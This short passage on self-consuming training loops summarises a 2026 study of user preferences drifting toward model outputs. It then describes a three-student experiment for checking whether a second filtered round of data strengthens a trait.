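Adding reference data from outside the loop in each round may limit the narrowing. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which users' tastes shift towards what the model produces. Training only on the outputs users select amplifies any early advantage until one kind of output dominates. But with a large enough share of reference data, the system settles at the same equilibrium wherever it starts. In a trait dataset, outputs from the original model could serve as the reference data, but too many of them would weaken the trait.

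A researcher can test whether a second filtered round is worthwhile by training three students from the original model. One is trained on the filtered second-round replies, another on an equally large random sample of second-round replies, and the third on the first-round dataset again with a new random seed. If the student trained on filtered second-round replies shows the trait most strongly, according to a judge that wasn't used for the selection, the second filter probably helped. Each dataset needs several training runs because Roe and colleagues' results varied so much between random seeds.
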